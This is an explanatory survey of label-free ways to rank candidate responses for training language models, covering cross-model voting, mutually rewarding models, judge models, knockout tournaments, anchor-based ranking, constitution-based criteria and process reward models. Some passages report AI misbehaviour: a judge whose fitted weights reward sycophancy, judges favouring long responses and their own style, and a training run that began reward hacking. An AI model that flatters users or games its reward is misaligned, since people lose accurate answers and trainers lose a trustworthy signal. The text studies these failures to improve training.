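A model can become better calibrated without giving more correct answers. On a question about what people gain by thinking hard about a new subject, the model initially gave "fatigue" a probability of 0.993 and the correct option, "knowledge", 0.004. After training, it still chose "fatigue", but the probabilities were 0.712 for "fatigue" and 0.138 for "knowledge". Van Niekerk and colleagues warn that RLSF may reinforce a confident error if the model lacks the relevant fact, since the method adds no outside knowledge.

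On RewardBench, a standard test, the reward models trained on these rankings scored the preferred response higher in 76% (Qwen) and 81% (Gemma) of maths pairs. URM, a reward model trained on human preferences, did so in 97%. Yet training Qwen against URM lowered its GSM8K accuracy to 46.82%. URM's ability to predict preferences between existing responses was evidently not enough to make it a good training signal for this model.

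### Ranking free text by similarity

A dialogue reply has no short answer whose tokens a program could locate. Yang and Kasneci (2024) made an early attempt to rank such text automatically in *Is Crowdsourcing Breaking Your Bank?*. They assumed that sensible responses to a question resemble one another, while bad ones go wrong in unrelated ways. For example, if a model is asked what "apple" means, two responses might describe a fruit and two others a technology company, while a bad response such as "I am full" would resemble none of them.

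They used TextRank, an algorithm that adapts Google's PageRank from web pages to text. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turns each response into a vector, and the angle between two vectors gives their similarity, S. Each response *i* then receives a weight:

W(i) = 0.15 + 0.85 × Σⱼ [S(i, j) / Σₖ S(j, k)] × W(j)

Each response divides its weight among the others in proportion to their similarity to it. A response ranks high if it resembles many others, especially high-ranking ones.

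Yang and Kasneci next clustered the responses and kept one from each cluster, to avoid pairing responses that meant the same thing. They formed pairs from responses some distance apart in the ranking. In one version, they also damaged the lower-ranked responses by changing words, adding or removing negations, or shuffling sentences. They trained a reward model on the pairs and used PPO to update GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, both with about 125 million parameters. Both models had already been trained on the datasets' reference answers, so only the ranking stage was label-free.

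On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, GPT-2 answered 52.6% of questions exactly right after ordinary fine-tuning, 55.6% with the ranking and 56.8% with the damaged responses as well. On film dialogue, BLEU rose from 7.75 to 8.93 and then to 10.12. Gains on everyday dialogue were small, and on some measures LoRA, a form of supervised fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, did better. The damaged responses rely on the researchers knowing in advance which kinds of change make a text worse, rather than on agreement.

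The researchers also compared the reward model's rankings with human ones, using 100 questions from each dialogue dataset and four responses per question. The order matched exactly for 83% of everyday dialogues and 63% of film dialogues, against about 4% for random orderings. But the three annotators often disagreed with one another, which makes a match with their rankings weaker evidence that the reward model ranks responses well. They disagreed most about film dialogue, where their agreement beyond chance was 19 on a scale where 100 is perfect.

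Scoring by similarity also favours typical candidates. If three of the four council summaries open with the budget and one opens with the library closure, the library summary will probably rank last, even if the closure was the most important decision.

### Votes from other models

If a model makes the same mistake in most of its samples, its own vote rewards the mistake. Other models can outvote it, but only if they do not make the same mistake. Suppose three models each answer 70% of questions correctly. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are right on

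0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78.4%

of questions. If they all give the same wrong answers to the same questions, the vote is right 70% of the time and the two extra models have added nothing.

On five benchmarks, Liu measured how strongly errors were correlated, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The correlation averaged 0.68 between repeated samples from one model, 0.52 between different Qwen models, and 0.47 between models from different families. So models from different families still tend to fail on the same questions, though less than repeated samples from one model do.

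A vote is least useful when every model gives the same wrong answer, because nothing in the votes then hints at a problem. Liu gives the chance of this for M models as:

s^M × E[(1 − p)^M]

Here *p* is the chance that a model answers a given question correctly, E is the average over questions, and *s* is the chance that a model that answers incorrectly gives the most popular wrong answer. With four models averaging 70% accuracy and *s* = 0.8, all four agree on a wrong answer about 0.3% of the time if every question is equally hard, and about 12% of the time if they all fail on the same 30% of questions.

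In Liu's tests, four models from different families agreed on a wrong answer for 0.4% of MATH-500 problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test whose ten answer options make it easier for wrong answers to coincide. The GPQA figure represents six questions. Two were correct answers that had been misgraded, and on the other four the models shared an assumption or a habit. For example, all four models gave an energy per mole when the reference answer was per gram. They also made the same modelling error in a problem about a particle accelerator and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536.

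Votes from other models can be a very good way to choose among existing candidates. Liu had Qwen3-235B write 12 solutions to each of 30 competition problems. Choosing by Qwen's own vote gave 36.7% accuracy. Choosing the solution whose answer had the most support from three other models gave 56.7%, the highest possible, since the remaining problems had no correct candidate. On GPQA, accuracy rose only from 33.3% to 35.9%, which could be due to chance.

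In a smaller experiment, Liu used the votes for training. A Qwen2.5 model wrote eight solutions to each of 6,000 GSM8K problems. Liu kept up to two whose answers matched a target and fine-tuned the model on them. The target was the model's own majority answer, the majority answer of three other models (Phi-3.5-mini, DeepSeek-Math-7B and Mathstral-7B), or the gold answer. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

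| Policy | Target | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Own vote | +1.5 | −2.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B | Other models' vote | +4.5 | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| 1.5B | Gold answer | +5.5 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| 7B | Own vote | +9.0 | +3.7 | +3.3 |
| 7B | Other models' vote | +8.5 | +5.7 | +2.7 |
| 7B | Gold answer | +10.5 | +1.7 | +2.7 |

On MATH-500, training the smaller policy on the other models' vote gave most of the improvement that gold answers gave, while training it on its own vote gave little. Both votes lowered its accuracy on GPQA and on GSM8K, the source of the training problems. For the larger policy, all three targets raised accuracy on every benchmark. Its own vote did slightly better than the other models' vote on MATH-500 and GPQA, although Liu's text describes the other models' vote as at least as good on every benchmark.

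Liu attributes the advantage at 1.5 billion parameters to different models making different errors. But two of the three voters had 7 billion parameters, so the small policy may have been learning from stronger models. The advantage on MATH-500 disappeared when the policy also had 7 billion parameters. Liu also ran each condition only once. At 7 billion parameters, gold answers improved GSM8K scores less than either vote did, which suggests that differences of a few points in these results could be noise.

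### Co-RL: two models that reward each other

In Liu's experiment, the voting models stayed fixed. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains the voters too. Two models each write 12 responses to a maths problem that has no reference answer. Each response earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the other model's majority answer. GRPO then updates each model separately.

The main experiments paired a Qwen2.5 model with a Llama model of similar size. In the version called Co-RL+, one of the two also saw the problems in a reworded form, such as a question about a triangle recast as one about paths in a park. The table gives average accuracy across seven benchmarks in maths, code and science:

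| Model | Before training | Own vote | Co-RL+ | Gold answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL+ had the best average for all four models, but it did not improve every benchmark score. Llama-3.1-8B became slightly worse on two coding benchmarks, falling from 65.2% to 64.6% on HumanEval and from 58.4% to 57.2% on MBPP. For Qwen2.5-7B, rewarding low token entropy reached 56.7%, which was 1.6 points below Co-RL+, while training on the model's own vote was 3.4 points below.

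A simplified analysis in the paper explains how two models can correct each other. It treats all wrong answers to a problem as one and assumes that both models learn at the same rate. A model trained on its own vote then becomes certain of the correct answer only if it starts with a probability above one half of giving it. Two models that reward each other both reach the correct answer if

p_A + p_B > 1

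where p_A and p_B are their starting probabilities. Suppose A starts at 0.9 and B at 0.2 on half of the problems, and the other way round on the rest. Trained on its own vote, each model ends up right on half of them. Trained on each other's, both end up right on all of them, because 0.9 + 0.2 is more than 1.

Under the same condition, a model can also lose a correct answer. If A starts at 0.7 and B at 0.2, the sum is below 1 and both models end up wrong, though A would have been right on its own. The method therefore depends on how often one model strongly favors the correct answer where the other is wrong.

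Before any training, Yang and colleagues compared pairs of models on 500 maths problems. In pairs from different families, exactly one model was right on 29% to 33% of problems. In pairs from the same family, including a model paired with itself, this fell to 19% to 25%. Two samples from Qwen2.5-7B gave the same wrong answer on 5.2% of problems, compared with 1.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

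During training, two models from the same family quickly came to agree. By the end, their majority answers matched on 80% of problems on average, compared with 68% for two models from different families and 60% when one of the two models from different families was also given reworded problems. Across 12 training runs, lower agreement was associated with larger gains over training a model on its own majority vote.

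Some of the gain could still come from the partner being stronger rather than different. The results for Qwen2.5-7B are the most informative on this point because its Llama partner started out weaker, averaging 44.7% against Qwen's 50.4%. Qwen still reached 58.2% with this partner, even without reworded problems. With the smaller Qwen2.5-3B as its partner, it reached 57.4%, and the smaller model improved from 42.1% to 47.8%. When Qwen2.5-3B supplied votes but was not trained, Qwen2.5-7B reached only 55.8%.

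Co-RL trains two models, so Yang and colleagues also compared it with training both models separately, each on its own votes. With the same number of responses per test question, the combined vote of the Co-RL pair was 2.0 to 3.1 points more accurate than that of the separately trained pair. The advantage also depends on when training stops, because training on a model's own vote can collapse. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.4% with Co-RL+ and 74.4% with its own vote in the main results, but by the end of training Co-RL led the own-vote method by about 22 points.

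## Scoring candidates with a judge model

A judge model can rank candidates that can't be tested by a program or compared by counting matching final answers, such as the four summaries of the town council's report. It takes little more than a prompt to set up, but its rankings depend on how the prompt frames the question and on biases unrelated to quality.

### One model that writes and judges

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) was an influential early demonstration of a model judging its own responses. Llama 2 70B wrote four responses to each prompt and graded each out of five, with one point for each of five requirements such as relevance. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a preference pair. The researchers trained the model on these pairs with DPO, and the updated model wrote and graded the next round's responses.

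After two rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, a set of everyday requests graded by GPT-4, had risen from 9.9% to 20.4%. Its grades also agreed slightly better with human rankings than before. But its responses had more than doubled in length, and language-model judges tend to favour long responses, so some of the gain may not reflect quality. The method also used human labels, since the researchers had first fine-tuned the model on human-written responses and on grading examples based on human rankings.

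### Four ways to ask

Yuan and colleagues' judge graded each response alone. A judge can also compare two responses, order a whole list, or check each response against a rubric one criterion at a time:

| Format | What the judge reads | What it returns | Calls for eight candidates | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade alone | One response | A number, often from 0 to 10 | 8 | Many ties; grades that drift between prompts |
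| Compare two | Two responses | The winner | 28, or 56 with both orders | Favouring a position; circular results |
| Order a list | All eight responses | A complete order | 1 | Favouring positions; missing or repeated candidates |
| Check a rubric | One response and one criterion | A number for that criterion | 8 per criterion | Ties on easy criteria; blindness to anything unlisted |

The prompts in Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, are typical. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, learned to research questions on the web and write long reports, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged them. Before training, GPT-4o wrote a rubric of five to seven criteria for each question. The judge saw the whole rubric when grading alone or comparing, so using a rubric does not by itself mean scoring each criterion separately. When the judge did score them separately, software combined the results:

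score = Σ wₖzₖ / Σ wₖ

Here *z* is the response's score on criterion *k*, between 0 and 1, and *w* is 3 for a critical criterion, 2 for an important one and 1 for an optional one. A response with 0.8 on a critical criterion, 0.5 on an important one and 1.0 on an optional one scores (2.4 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 6 = 0.73.

When the judge grades each response separately, it produces ties because it never sees the other candidates. It may give most of them a 7 or an 8, which leaves little signal for training. Making the judge choose between two responses avoids these ties, but when the two are equally good, its choice is a guess that looks like a real preference. Pairwise results can also contradict each other. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each response has one win and the three are still tied.

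Ordering a list takes a single call, but the judge has to compare eight responses at once. Small models do poorly at all of these tasks. Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026), in *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, tested 13 models with at most 8 billion parameters on RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the best of four responses and random guessing would score 25%. The models averaged 17.3% when grading responses individually, 19.7% when comparing pairs and 21.0% when ordering the list. Results below chance suggest that many verdicts were ties or unusable. The smallest OLMo 2 model's average of 1.7% on pairs is hard to explain by bad judgement alone.

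### Order, length and the judge's own style

Judges tend to favour responses in certain positions, such as the first one they read. Shuffling the candidates before each verdict keeps the same one from benefiting every time, so averaging several verdicts reduces the error. It does not correct any single verdict. Another remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the number of calls.

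Devine (2024), in *Are You Sure?*, measured how stable a judge's rankings are. Seven models answered 2,714 prompts in 62 languages, and GPT-4 ranked each set of seven responses five times, with the responses presented in a new random order each time. Only 8.4% of top-ranked responses came first all five times, and 20.2% of bottom-ranked ones came last all five times. Candidates from a single policy are usually more alike than responses from seven different models, so their rankings may be even less stable.

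Devine measured the agreement among the five rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when they show no agreement:

W = 12S / [m²(n³ − n)]

Here *m* is the number of rankings and *n* the number of candidates. *S* is the sum of the squared differences between each candidate's rank total and the average total. For example, a judge might rank the four council summaries three times, placing A 1st, 1st and 2nd, B 2nd, 3rd and 1st, C 3rd, 2nd and 3rd, and D last each time. The totals are 4, 6, 8 and 12, their average is 7.5, and *S* is 35. *W* is then 420 / 540, or 0.78.

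Devine combined the five rankings, took the best and worst response to each prompt, and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on them. Training on only the half of the prompts whose rankings agreed most (those with the highest W) matched or beat training on all of them in five of six languages. Because GPT-4 Turbo graded the results, they show only that GPT-4's stable rankings were more useful for getting high scores from a closely related judge, not whether those rankings were right.

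Repeating the ranking with the responses in different orders doesn't remove a judge's preference for long responses or for its own style, because neither depends on a response's position in the list. In Devine's data, GPT-4 ranked its own responses highest, with an average of 26.8 points over the five rankings, against 21.5 for the next model, Command R+. GPT-4 may well have been the best of the seven models, but its own rankings aren't enough to establish that. A judge from another model family might not have the same preference for GPT-4's style, and comparing the average length of high- and low-ranked responses is an easy way to spot a preference for length.

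### Knockout tournaments

Comparing all pairs of eight candidates takes 28 calls. Yang and colleagues' method, Tournament-GRPO, needs fewer:

1. Shuffle the eight candidates and split them into four pairs.
2. Have the judge pick the winner of each pair. Winners earn a point and advance.
3. Repeat with the four winners, then with the last two. This takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 comparisons.
4. Run the whole tournament again with a new shuffle, three times in all, for 21 comparisons.
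5. Add up each candidate's points, *s*, and rescale them:

reward = (s − lowest s) / (highest s − lowest s)

A single tournament gives only a coarse ranking. The winner gets three points, the other finalist two, the two losing semi-finalists one each, and the remaining four none. A good candidate that meets the best one in the first round therefore ties with the worst. Running more tournaments with different opponents breaks many of these ties. If the highest total after three tournaments is 8 points and the lowest is 0, a candidate with 4 points gets a reward of 0.5.

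Rescaling also enlarges small differences. In one example from training, two responses proposed a research method for studying poor sanitation in South Africa. Both were relevant and correctly formatted, but one was better organised, and the other contained the heading "Queenship and Reliability". The better one received a tournament reward of 1 and the other 0.

The table shows scores on Deep Research Bench, a set of research tasks, after one pass through the training data. The judge used in training graded the responses first. Yang and colleagues then had a different model, Qwen3-30B, grade models from the same stage of training:

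| Source of the reward | Judge calls per prompt | Graded by the training judge | Graded by the other judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 32.13 | 14.12 |
| One grade per response | 8 | 38.60 | 30.45 |
| One grade per criterion | 40 to 56 | 42.79 | 24.22 |
| All pairs | 28 | 46.25 | 35.50 |
| One tournament | 7 | 42.40 | 38.64 |
| Two tournaments | 14 | 51.01 | 42.02 |
| Three tournaments | 21 | 52.28 | 38.71 |
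| Four tournaments | 28 | 46.33 | 43.06 |

Comparing candidates with each other mostly gave better results than grading each one alone. The one exception was a single tournament, which scored slightly lower than separate grades for each criterion when the training judge evaluated the results. That judge also scored separate grades higher than a single overall grade, but the other judge scored them six points lower, so much of their apparent advantage depended on which judge was used for evaluation.

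All four tournament settings beat all pairs under the other judge, so the gains were not specific to the training judge. But both judges are Qwen models and may share some biases. The best number of tournaments is unclear, since three did best with the training judge and four with the other. After a second pass through the data, the model trained with three tournaments fell to 47.81 with the training judge, below the 50.57 for all pairs, while the one trained with four rose to 55.04. Each result comes from a single training run, so these changes may be partly due to chance.

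Yang and colleagues also tested the models on HealthBench-Professional, a set of medical tasks. Training with two tournaments gave a score of 52.54, compared with 51.69 for all pairs, but training with one, three or four gave slightly lower scores than all pairs. Tournaments reduced training time more clearly than they improved scores. Training took 68 hours with three tournaments and 89 with all pairs. The time fell by a smaller proportion than the number of calls because each round of a tournament has to wait for the previous one.

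### Placing candidates among ranked anchors

A tournament discards its comparisons once the policy has been updated. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes a way to reuse earlier verdicts. For each prompt, the method keeps a short list of older responses, called anchors, ordered from worst to best. Four anchors divide the scale into five intervals, one below the worst anchor, one above the best, and three in between.

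For each new candidate, the judge reads the prompt, the rubric, the ordered anchors and the candidate, and returns the interval where the candidate belongs. This takes one call per candidate, and the calls can run at the same time. If two or more candidates land in the same interval, one more call puts them in order. Suppose that of eight candidates, three beat the best anchor, two fall into the interval below it, and each of the other three lands in an interval of its own. Placing the candidates takes eight calls, and ordering the two groups takes two more.

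The method turns the final order into evenly spaced rewards:

reward = −1 + 2q / (G − 1)

where *G* is the number of candidates and *q* is the number of candidates ranked below this one. With eight candidates, the worst gets −1, the next −0.71, and the best 1.

A fixed scale would stop being useful as the policy improved, because most candidates would be above the best anchor. The method therefore adds anchors at either end when candidates fall outside the scale, and inside any interval that contains three or more candidates. It drops anchors in parts of the scale where no candidate has fallen for three passes through the data. Over four passes, the average list grew from 4 anchors to about 7.5. Most of the added anchors were the policy's own responses.

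The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 1,000 prompts from Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt. The score is the average over four benchmarks of open-ended requests:

| Source of the reward | Judge calls in training | Judge tokens in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grade per response | 31,374 | 25 million | 53.06 |
| Three tournaments | 84,000 | 157 million | 56.82 |
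| All pairs | 104,028 | 201 million | 57.71 |
| RankBuffer, starting from Nectar responses | 36,861 | 89 million | 57.27 |
| RankBuffer, starting from the policy's responses | 28,378 | 76 million | 55.34 |

RankBuffer made about nine calls for each group of eight candidates and nearly matched the result of comparing all pairs. It made only 17% more calls than grading each candidate individually, but used more than three times as many tokens, because each call that places a candidate includes every anchor. Three tournaments did slightly worse than all pairs, so this experiment did not reproduce the large advantage that Yang and colleagues found for tournaments.

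Both parts of the procedure improved the scores. Without the calls that order candidates within an interval, the average fell to 54.34. Giving the judge only the anchors' labels in order, without their text, lowered the AlpacaEval 2 score from 82.8 to 51.9.

Qwen3-30B judged the candidates in training and also graded all four benchmarks, so the grading was not independent. The results show that a ranking that takes little compute can work about as well as one that takes much more when this model is the judge, but not that anyone else would rate the responses higher. The default version also relies on a stronger model's judgements. According to Devine, GPT-4 ranked the Nectar responses, and *RankBuffer* takes its first anchors from that ranking. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was also given the ranked responses when it wrote the rubrics. Starting from the policy's own responses removes the GPT-4-ranked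 anchors but keeps the rubrics, and it lowers the score by about two points.

### Ranking by written principles

A judge can also rank candidates by how well they follow a document that describes how a model should behave. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) did this without human rankings, using the human-written constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models, which covers matters such as honesty, helpfulness and avoiding harm.

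The model being trained acts as the judge. It receives the whole constitution, the prompt and all the candidates, explains in two or three sentences which response best fits the principles, and then names that response. Software removes the chosen response and runs the judge again on the rest until the ranking is complete. Ranking eight candidates takes seven calls, because only one response is left after the seventh. Picking the best remaining response is simpler than writing out a full ranking, though an early mistake still affects the final order.

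Gaebler and colleagues didn't train on these rankings directly. They first used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn the constitution into 329 criteria, such as whether a response overstates its certainty, and kept 89 that mattered for their tests. The model being trained scored every candidate on each of them. They then looked for weights that would make a weighted sum of these scores reproduce the rankings. Under the statistical model they used, the chance that the judge picks response *y* from those remaining is:

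P(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(remaining responses))

where *r* is the weighted sum. If three responses have sums of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, the chance of picking the first is 0.51. The chance of then picking the second from the remaining two is 0.62, so this complete order has a probability of about 0.32. The fitted weights are those that make the observed rankings most probable. In a separate set of prompts, the response with the highest weighted sum became the one for the model to imitate.

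The fitted weights show what the judge rewarded, which the ranking alone does not. When Gemma 3 12B ranked the candidates, the weight for sycophancy (skewing a judgement towards what the user wants to hear) was positive, although the constitution discourages it. The weight was close to zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B. Including the principles in the prompt was evidently not enough to make Gemma's rankings follow them.

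The researchers could then change the weight. They tested the trained models by asking them to rate the same text after the user had said they liked it or disliked it. Penalising sycophancy substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings for all three models but did not eliminate it. This held for arguments too, although training had covered only poems and mathematical solutions.

A judge cannot always detect sycophancy from the response alone, because praise may be deserved. The judge therefore compared the response with a new one, generated from the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the two responses gave very different verdicts, the original counted as sycophantic, whatever reasons it gave.

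Scoring fixed criteria can also keep some biases out of training. Gaebler and colleagues altered rankings of job recommendations to favour gender stereotypes. GPT-OSS models trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the weighted criteria changed little. One criterion measured unequal treatment, but none recorded which gender a recommendation suited, so the weights could not directly reward stereotypes.

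This control requires many calls to the judge, with at least 712 needed to score eight candidates on 89 criteria. The experiments also tested only whether changing the weights changes a model's behaviour, not whether training on the judge's original rankings improves a model. And because the models imitated responses from a fixed set, the results don't show how reliable the weighted criteria would be if a policy wrote new responses to maximise them.

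### Finding labels that predict one another

Most of these judges had already learned from human preferences. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a way to build a judge from a model that has only had pre-training. Each example is a claim, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and the model has to label it true or false. The method looks for the set of labels that maximises:

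α × Σ log P(label | its claim, all the other labelled claims) − contradictions

The first term is high when the model can easily predict each label from the others. Labels that all follow one idea, such as helpfulness, are more predictable than labels that follow helpfulness in some cases and length in others. The second term counts contradictions, such as labelling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. This term is needed because marking every claim true would also make the labels predictable. The constant α sets the balance between the two terms.

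Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the method searches step by step:

1. Give eight examples random labels.
2. Pick another example and have the model choose its label, with the labelled examples in the prompt.
3. Change labels where necessary to remove contradictions.
4. Keep the new set if its score is higher. If it is lower, sometimes keep it anyway, but less often as the search goes on, so that early mistakes don't trap the search.
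5. Repeat, then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

A Llama 3 judge trained this way agreed with the majority of four human labellers 68.0% of the time on Alpaca, a set of paired responses to everyday requests. Agreement was 65.5% when the judge was trained on labels from individual people and 65.2% when it was trained on GPT-4o's labels. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the method scored 90.9%, compared with 92.0% for training on gold answers.

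The researchers then labelled 5,000 comparisons with the pre-trained version of Claude 4 Sonnet, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train an assistant. The assistant's average score matched that of one trained with human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on maths and coding. The scores came from another reward model, the one Anthropic used for Claude 4 Opus, so they are not direct evidence of what people would prefer.

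The method can find only concepts the model has already learned. In one test, whichever of two poems mentioned the sun counted as the better one. The judge did no better than chance, because the unlabelled poems gave no indication of that rule. Anyone who wants the judge to apply an unusual standard still has to state it or supply labelled examples.

### Judging each step of a solution

A process reward model scores every step of a solution, which normally takes labels showing where each solution first goes wrong. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, replaced those labels with a language model's own probabilities. They put a plus sign after each step that they supposed correct and a minus sign after the first supposed error, then measured how probable the model found those signs:

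score(error at step j) = log p(− after step j) + Σ log p(+ after each earlier step)

Suppose a solution has three steps, and the model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 to a plus sign after steps 1, 2 and 3. The probability that the first error is at step 1 is 0.10, at step 2 is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18, and at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50. The probability of no error is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.22.

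The method scores many solutions in one long prompt, so that the marked solutions serve as examples for those that follow. As with the true and false labels, giving every solution the same mark could score well without being correct, so the researchers added a correction. They then trained a process reward model to choose error positions with high joint scores. The trained model reads one solution at a time.

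Both the scorer and the new model were versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first error in a solution, and its score, out of 100, combines accuracy on flawed and flawless solutions. Joint scoring and training raised this score from 49.8 to 58.3 on school-level problems and from 26.6 to 39.8 on the hardest set.

The researchers ranked whole solutions by the score of the last step. Picking the best of eight solutions this way gave an average accuracy of 60.1% on three maths benchmarks, compared with 60.0% for an otherwise identical model trained with human step labels. These similar scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test hardly separates good judges from mediocre ones. Nine supervised models all scored between 60.0% and 60.8%, while a perfect choice would have given 69.1%.

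Training a policy on the scores is a harder test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 82.9% on MATH-500 when trained with this reward and 80.1% with gold answers. The general model Qwen2.5-7B reached 73.2% with the new reward and 74.1% with gold answers, but Gadetsky and colleagues had to take the first figure from a checkpoint saved before reward hacking began. The method is label-free only in a limited sense, because the scoring model had already been instruction-tuned, though not on step-level labels.

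### Inferring the prompt from the response

Judging is hard for small models, but they may still be able to guess what request a response was answering. Wang and colleagues use this in a method called FLIP. A model reads only the response and writes the instruction that would most plausibly have produced it. The score is the overlap between the words of that instruction and those of the real prompt:

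F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where *P* is the share of words in the inferred instruction that also appear in the real one, and *R* is the share of words in the real instruction that appear in the inferred one. Suppose the prompt is "Summarise the town council's report in one paragraph". From one candidate, the model infers "Summarise the council's report on the town budget". Five of the eight words match in each direction, so the candidate scores 0.63. From a rambling candidate, it infers "Explain how town councils work". Only "town" matches, and the score is 0.15.

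FLIP needs one call per candidate, with no rubric or reference answer. On RewardBench 2, the 13 small models averaged 34.5% with FLIP and 17.3% to 21.0% with the three direct judging methods. Wang and colleagues report this as an average improvement of 79.6%, but that is relative to direct judging scores below the 25% expected from guessing.

Most of the gain came from questions that test whether a response stays on topic, where FLIP scored 59.6%. Its scores were close to chance on factual accuracy (27.9%), maths (27.2%) and following precise instructions (23.3%). With large models, the advantage mostly disappeared even on the staying-on-topic questions, where GPT-4.1 scored 75.0% with FLIP and 73.4% as an ordinary judge.

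The method still improved training. Wang and colleagues used GRPO to train OLMo 3 7B on 12,000 real user prompts and tested it on five benchmarks of reasoning, science, maths and instruction following. When Qwen3-1.7B supplied the scores, the average rose from 62.3 to 64.6 with FLIP and to 63.5 with direct grades. With Qwen3-4B, it rose to 64.9 with FLIP and 64.1 with direct grades.

FLIP does not suit requests that a model ought to refuse, because the request may be much harder to infer from a good refusal than from a harmful answer. A response can also score well just by repeating the prompt. For the council report, FLIP would penalise an off-topic summary, but the right prompt could still be inferred from a summary that invented a decision.

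## Sampling candidates and choosing which to compare

A set of candidates is useful for training only if some are better than others and the scoring function gives the better ones higher scores. Developers control this by choosing the prompts, the sampling method, the number of samples, and which samples to pair.

### Prompts that are too easy or too hard

With pass/fail scores, a prompt is wasted when all its candidates pass or all fail. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, call such a group degenerate, because GRPO then learns nothing from any of its candidates. If each candidate passes independently with probability *p*, the chance of this in a group of *G* is:

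p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight candidates, the chance that all are right or all are wrong is 0.8% at a pass rate of 0.5, 17% at 0.8 or 0.2, and 43% at 0.9 or 0.1. Sampling such groups is wasteful because generating responses takes up much of the training time. Generation took 49% of each step in Gholipour and colleagues' measurements, which used fairly short responses, and more than 90% in some earlier measurements with long ones.

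Replacing the wasted prompts also takes time. If 40% of prompts produce only failures, filling a batch with other prompts means sampling 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.67, times as many. AERO, the method in *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), adapts the sampling to avoid some of this waste. It cut training compute by about 48% for the same total number of responses, and its accuracy matched or beat that of ordinary GRPO. Those tests graded responses as correct or incorrect, but the same waste can occur with any pass/fail score. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) describes a two-stage alternative that draws a few candidates for each prompt, then uses the rest of a fixed budget on the prompts whose scores vary most.

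Varied scores don't show that the ranking is right, though. When most but not all samples for a hard prompt share the same wrong answer, majority voting produces varied scores but ranks the wrong answer highest.

Scores with many possible values rarely tie, so easy prompts can still be useful. Xiao, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Self-Play Preference Optimization*, measured a prompt's difficulty by the average score that a reward model gave ten sampled responses. They used more than 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied requests. For training, they sampled five responses per prompt, paired the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring, and applied DPO. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for response length, after training on the hardest quarter of the prompts or on an equal number of easier ones:

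| Policy | Before training | Hardest quarter | Easier prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 18.1% | 24.2% | 29.5% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.6% | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.8% | 34.3% | 34.8% |

Hard prompts improved every model, but they helped the first two less than easier prompts did. Dropping the hardest quarter of the full set slightly improved both. For Llama, the strongest of the three, prompt difficulty made almost no difference, so a prompt that is too hard for one model may suit a stronger one.

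Because the method compares scores between prompts, a low average score might reflect how the reward model scores certain topics rather than real difficulty. Two checks make this less likely. GPT-4o's difficulty ratings, sorted into four levels, matched the reward model's for more than 85% of a sample of prompts. Xiao and colleagues also compared two policies and found that more than 9,000 prompts were in the hardest quarter for both, compared with about 3,800 expected by chance.

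Training from easy to hard did not make the hard prompts more useful, and neither did picking the chosen response from 20 samples or taking it from a stronger model. Training on only the easiest 30% of prompts improved results. That benefit may not carry over to hard skills such as integration, where *LADDER* made progress by generating easier variants of the problems its model could not solve.

### Temperature and other sources of variety

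Temperature is the simplest way to make candidates differ. To apply a temperature *T*, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to 0.94 and 0.06, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 0.67 and 0.33.

Raising the sampling temperature produces fewer near-copies but more mistakes. On difficult problems in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025), it lowered the accuracy of a single sample. When the researchers picked the best of many samples, some high-temperature runs overtook the standard one, partly because they repeated fewer solutions. At the highest temperatures, quality fell so far that extra samples never made up for it. *IRPM* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in training a reward model that writes judgements.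 Low temperatures made the sampled judgements too alike to compare usefully, while high temperatures made their scores noisier and training less stable.

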